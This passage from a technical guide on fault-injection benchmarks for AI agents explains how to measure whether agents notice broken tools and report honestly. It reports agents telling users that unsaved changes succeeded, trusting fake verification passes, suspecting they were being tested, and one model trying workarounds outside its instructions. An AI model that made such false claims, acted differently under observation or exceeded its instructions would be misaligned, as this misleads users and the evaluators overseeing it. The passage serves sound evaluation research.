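so its score is 31 points, give or take 11. If another agent scores 40 with a similar margin, the gap of 9 points has a margin of about 15, and the benchmark can't tell which agent is better. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Running 20 tasks five times each is a poor substitute for 100 tasks. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same task, the margin is 24 points.

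The designer should publish both rates as well as the score. An agent with rates of 39% and 8% also scores 31, but its problem is excessive doubt.

### Making the fault discoverable

Suppose the broken scanner returns the same output as a working one on a clean repository, and nothing else the agent can reach differs between the two cases. Any agent will then give the same mix of answers in both, so its expected score is zero however honest it is. To do better, the agent needs another probe that gives different results in the two cases, such as planting a fake key, comparing the number of files scanned with the number in the repository, or searching the files directly.

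The fault has to affect any test the agent runs on the tool too. If the benchmark breaks only the scanner's first call, an agent that then plants a fake key and scans again will find it and reasonably conclude that the scanner works. The benchmark would mark the agent down even though its check was sensible.

Before testing any agent, the designer should confirm that each fault can be discovered using only the tools and information the agent will have. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made this a condition for including a case.

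### What counts as counterevidence

SSCBench, published in October 2026, tests whether an agent that relied on a fault had already seen evidence against it. It uses the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The researchers injected four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Where the counterevidence is | Runs in which the agent relied on the fault |
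|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | A return date that is too early | The outbound flight in the same reply | 149 of 149 |
| Payment source | The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record | 47 of 58 |
| Suppressed write | "Success" for a change that the tool never saved | The reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

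Each fault has a written "fault contract". It specifies the false claim, the record and request it concerns, the source that can contradict it, and why that source is enough. An observation counts as counterevidence only if it meets five conditions. For a flight change that the tool never saved, they work as follows:

- **Authority.** The source must be at least as authoritative as the faulty reply. The stored reservation qualifies.
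- **Entity.** It must concern the same reservation.
- **Scope.** It must concern the same request. Reading the reservation before the attempted change doesn't count, nor does reading it after another change has overwritten the same field.
- **Independence.** The fault must not have altered the source to match the false claim.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with the rules the agent already knows, the observation must contradict the claim. What only the researchers know doesn't count.

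The last condition excludes some observations that are merely relevant. For example, a product record lists the valid options, but it contradicts a wrong option in an order only once the agent can tell the item's actual option.

He et al. accepted 30 cases of each kind, 120 in all. For each case, they recorded a sequence of ordinary tool calls that reveals the counterevidence before the agent first uses the affected fact.

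### Evidence that arrives too late

An agent may never make those calls, or may make them too late. After a suppressed write, for example, it might tell the customer that the flight has changed and only then read the reservation. The researchers therefore recorded when the counterevidence first appeared in each run and when the agent first used the affected fact.

They tested five models: two from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. The main results use one run per case and model. For suppressed writes, the paper's figures give this breakdown:

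| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Agent relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the fault in 101 runs. They had already seen the counterevidence in only 17 of those runs, and in the other 84 they had not looked in time. Failing to check was therefore most of the problem, but a developer who saw only the overall rate of 72% might conclude that agents ignore contrary evidence.

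GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false result in one. DeepSeek V4-pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the false result every time. GPT-5.6-terra usually checked the reservation, but in 20 of 25 runs it did so only after using the false result.

A benchmark designer could also change the result a great deal by adding or removing one hint in the interface. In a separate comparison with four of the models, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. Agents then saw the counterevidence in time in 0 of 115 runs, down from 54, and relied on the fault in all 115, up from 76.

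When the researchers also changed the stored reservation to match the false success message, reliance rose from 47 of the 56 pairs of runs to all 56. This suggests that the agents that had resisted the fault did so because of what they read in the record.

An agent's final message may not show that it made a false claim earlier. Of the 27 agents that saw the reservation too late, 26 no longer claimed the false success at the end, but 14 of the 17 that saw it in time and relied on the fault anyway still claimed it. A benchmark should score the first and final claims separately and check whether the agent repaired any harm it did in between.

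The agents chose whether to look, so the breakdown by timing doesn't prove that looking caused the better results. Each model attempted a faulted task only if it had solved the clean version, so the models faced slightly different sets of tasks. Unlike the crossed design, SSCBench doesn't score needless doubt about a working tool.

### Placing the fault and checking that it fired

The simplest way to inject a fault is to intercept a tool's reply before it reaches the agent. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each injection specifies where to intercept, which input or call triggers it, and what to change. The fault also has to make a difference. If the benchmark redirects a call to the wrong tool, for example, that tool must behave differently from the right one.

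*AgentCheck* isolates the effect of a fault by recording and replaying tool replies:

1. The agent does the task with working tools while the software stores every reply.
2. The agent does the same task again. The software replays the stored replies but changes one of them. If the agent makes a call that it didn't make before, the tool answers it live.
3. The developer adds a possible fix, and the software repeats the run with the same fault.

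The third run shows whether the fix works against that exact fault. AgentCheck has 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault, including stale data, permission errors and malicious instructions hidden in a reply. With automatic retries, the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, handled all ten timeouts, up from three. The fault affected only one call, so the retry returned the real answer. Retries didn't help with stale data, where the agent's score fell from four to three, because a stale reply looks like a success and doesn't trigger a retry.

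In ten of AgentCheck's scenarios, a tool returns an empty result without an error. To pass, the agent has to treat the empty result as missing information, not as a negative finding. DeepSeek passed nine, while Llama and GPT-4.1 mini passed one each. But AgentCheck's list of faults has no case where an empty result is the right answer, so DeepSeek's score can't show whether it can tell the two apart or just treats every empty result as missing information. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, so it doesn't test tools that stay broken or fail together.

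The designer must also choose how long each fault lasts, because this determines whether the agent should retry. In RetryRealistic, the test system behind *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, timeouts clear on half of retries, while permission errors never clear. The illustrative design needs faults that last for the whole run, or they might disappear during the agent's known-answer test.

Some planned faults never happen, as in the 118 of 2,100 RetryRealistic runs where the agent didn't make the targeted call. In the crossed design, faults that don't happen would inflate the score. Suppose the scanner keeps working in 10 of the 100 runs that should have a broken scanner and a key. The scanner finds the key in those runs, so false "no keys" claims fall from 61 to about 55, and the score rises from 31 to 37 even though the agent is no better.

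Deleting all such runs would also discard serious overclaims, because an agent that claims to have scanned the repository without calling the scanner never triggers the fault. The benchmark should keep those runs and separately count the ones in which the agent called the tool but the fault didn't change the output.

### Runs with working tools

Agents make mistakes and raise false alarms even when nothing is broken. Kraishan found that agents complained about correct results in more than a quarter of trials. Without clean runs, a researcher could blame these errors on the injected fault. Gurram therefore compared each run that had a wrong argument with a clean run of the same task.

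AgentFaultBench, which Sachin Gupta built on a private copy of GitLab, shows how large the baseline error can be. In one set of 32 runs with no tool failures, GPT-4.1 produced the right files and issues every time but met the full requirements in only 17. In the other 15, it skipped required reading and verification and didn't give its answer in the right format.

Clean runs should include surprising results that are correct. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools always worked but returned values that differed from what a model might remember. Another 250 questions needed no tool. Grok-4.3 did best on the questions that required a tool, calling it and using its result properly 86% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one.

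Soni can therefore distinguish a model that skips the tool from one that calls it and ignores the answer. But the benchmark contains no broken tools, so it doesn't penalise a model for believing every reply. It can even penalise justified doubt, because the values were chosen to conflict with plausible ones and a model that rejects such a value counts as ignoring the result. Adding matching questions in which the surprising value is wrong would test whether a model doubts tool results only when it should.

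### Repeating runs and varying the fault rate

Running each task once can also mislead, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row 43% of the time. Real runs of the same task are rarely independent, so a benchmark has to measure repeated success directly.

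ReliabilityBench also rewords the user's requests and makes tools fail at different rates. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with moderately reworded ones. The experiments used only two runs per setting, too few to say much about consistency.

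The faults occur at random, with a 17.5% chance on each tool call at the medium level. A task with two calls has a 68% chance of running without a fault, while a task with five calls has a 38% chance. Longer tasks are usually harder as well, so the results mix the effects of difficulty and faults. Breaking one chosen call in every task avoids this problem.

The comparisons between types of fault are weak too. Aayush Gupta concludes that rate limits, which temporarily block an agent that makes too many calls, do the most damage. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of the 80 runs with rate limits and 98.75% of the 80 runs with timeouts, a difference of four runs.

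As a test of honesty, the benchmark is limited mainly by what it measures. Half of its medium-level faults are designed to return partial, outdated or restructured data, but its fault count includes only explicit errors. It also grades only the final state of the simulated service, so an agent that falsely claims to have booked a flight gets the same score as one that admits the booking failed.

### Grading the report and the work

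Checking the final state is still useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it can't show whether the agent's own checks were real. In some AgentFaultBench runs, a verification tool returned a fake pass without checking anything. GPT-4o mini left the right files and issues in all 24 of these runs, so a grader based only on the files could not have distinguished them from clean runs. The model met the full requirements, including a genuine verification, in only one of the 24, compared with 22 of 24 clean runs.

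A neutral message offering the agent one more turn raised the number from 1 to 23. The software sent this message when the agent had tried to verify its work but had no valid result, so the timing was a hint. As with SSCBench's cue, a benchmark can change an agent's behaviour just by interrupting it.

The benchmark should also score an honest stop separately from a failure. In AgentFaultBench's main comparison, more detailed advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points compared with the neutral message. In all 20 cases where only the neutral message led to success, the agent that received the advice stopped and reported that its work was incomplete because of a rate limit. Those reports were accurate, but the agent had given up on a temporary fault. A single success rate would count these runs the same as false claims of success.

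The required answer format can make this harder to measure. In AgentFaultBench, a successful answer has three fixed fields, one of which states that the work is verified, so there is little room for caveats. The illustrative benchmark should let the agent write an ordinary report instead.

In the crossed design, the benchmark's builders set in advance whether there is a key and whether the scanner works. A language-model judge only has to classify what the agent claimed, which is easier than judging whether the agent behaved well. He et al. tested judges on the harder question of whether an agent had relied on the fault. A judge given only the run and the tools' rules had an F1 score of 0.64. Adding the fault contract raised the score to 0.82, but among the agents it judged, the judge still wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 that had met a fault without relying on it. Such a judge tends to detect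 the fault and treat it as evidence that the agent relied on it.

Two grading methods can also disagree about the same runs. DeepSeek passed 105 of 120 scenarios under *AgentCheck*'s fixed rules, but the paper's language-model judge labelled 55% of DeepSeek's runs as having treated faulty or malicious data as correct. *AgentCheck* relies on the rules and treats the judge's figure as an upper limit. The judge had agreed fairly well with two human graders on a sample of labels, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.87, so such agreement doesn't guarantee a sound overall rate.

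Kappa can be low even when graders mostly agree, if a label is rare. In Soni's study, three graders agreed 95% of the time on whether a model had called a tool unnecessarily, but kappa was only 0.23. Most models almost never did this, so graders who answered "no" each time would agree nearly as often. A designer should publish the raw agreement alongside kappa and have people check plenty of examples from each cell.

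A second grading program can catch coding mistakes in the first. Sachin Gupta wrote a separate checker, and its results matched the original's on all 1,879 outcomes that both could assess. But both programs read the same saved records, so neither could detect an error in how the software recorded them, and no person checked the labels.

Some runs crash or end without a clear result, and dropping them would hide uncertainty. AgentFaultBench instead keeps them as unknown and calculates how much they could change the result. For GPT-4.1, the advice seemed to raise success by 1.1 points, but depending on the unknown outcomes, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 11.1.

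### Realistic faults and suspicious agents

Faults should resemble those of real tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested a rule-based monitor that missed many more failures when the failures imitated those of real systems, so artificial faults can make a safeguard look better than it is. A designer could copy documented faults, such as a scanner that skips unsupported packages or a search service that ignores a misnamed filter.

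Even with realistic faults, the results don't show how often agents mislead users in practice, because the designer chose how often tools break. To estimate that, a developer has to combine the benchmark's rates with the tool's failure record. Suppose a scanner fails on 100 of 1,000 repositories, and 30 of those 100 contain a key. An agent with the typical rate of 61% would wrongly clear about 18 of those 30.

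A broken tool can also make an agent suspect a test. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced an incident involving OpenAI's agents, many agents wrote that they were probably in a test. Their most common guess was that it was testing whether they would fabricate an answer to an impossible task. One model, GLM 5.2, found a broken connection to a file and reasoned that the benchmark was testing whether it would use the connection, give up or invent the data.

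Suspicion doesn't always make agents more careful. GLM 5.2 also took the task for a test of ability, which led it to try workarounds outside its instructions. The researchers think that awareness of testing probably affected their results but was not the main reason for the behaviour they saw.

In the crossed design, an agent that always suspects it is being tested may be more cautious in every run, which affects both rates. If it becomes suspicious only when a tool breaks, its score will overstate how honest it is in ordinary work. The designer can make faults less conspicuous by mixing them with many ordinary tasks whose tools work. Recording how often agents mention being tested in each cell also helps, although an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

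### When the benchmark's own tools break

A benchmark's tools can also fail in ways that nobody planned, and if nobody notices, the model looks incapable or dishonest. Soni excluded one model because the software had garbled its output. Another model registered no valid tool calls, possibly because the software failed to read them. Both would have looked like very poor models on a leaderboard.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents' compliance, reports four silent faults in its own test environment. Queries in an unfamiliar format returned nothing, misspelled filters returned the whole database, and every request about a portfolio returned the same plausible figures. The fourth fault was in the order of the records, which kept agents from ever reaching the ones they were not supposed to use. No test had failed because of it, and the researchers found it only by looking for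 ways the environment might be protecting the agents. They invalidated six pilot runs, discarded another 45, and now run a script of 15 checks before collecting data.

Reading the records of finished runs can reveal other problems. Mohl and colleagues built language-model readers for four kinds of benchmark flaw: leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and answers that are easy to guess. The readers examined 895 runs for broken tools, and people checked 167 of them. GPT-5.4 caught most of the confirmed cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught few, but both raised many false alarms. The researchers estimate that only 16% of the runs GPT-5.4 flagged, and 12% of those Claude flagged, had a real problem.

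Commands often fail during normal work, so a reader has to know which failures a benchmark includes on purpose. For instance, CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research, and installing missing software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a flaw, while Claude recognised that it was intended. Even so, software setup problems were by far the most common reason for failure on CORE-Bench's medium-difficulty tasks, so a low score there may be a poor measure of whether a model can reproduce research. The setup problems also hid others, including timeouts and failed calls to outside services.

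A designer can work out how many runs somebody needs to read. If a share v of runs has a flaw and the reader spots a share s of those flaws, the chance of finding none in n runs is

(1 − vs)ⁿ

Suppose the designer wants to rule out a flaw that affects at least 5% of runs. Mohl and colleagues assume that a person spots 80% of flaws, so a person who reviews about 75 runs and finds nothing has less than a 5% chance of having missed such a flaw. A language model that spots half of flaws needs to review about 120 runs. At the 17% sensitivity they measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it needs about 350.

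This works only for flaws that leave some trace in the record, which a silently shortened list may not.

Scripted agents can expose some of these hidden faults, because the designer knows what each should score. In the illustrative benchmark, one script would always accept the scanner's result, another would always reject it, and a third would plant a fake key to test the scanner before deciding. The first two should score 0 and the third 100. If the third scores only 60, some faults may not be discoverable, the scanner may be broken in runs where it should work, or the grader may be scoring reports incorrectly. The designer can find the cause before testing a real model.
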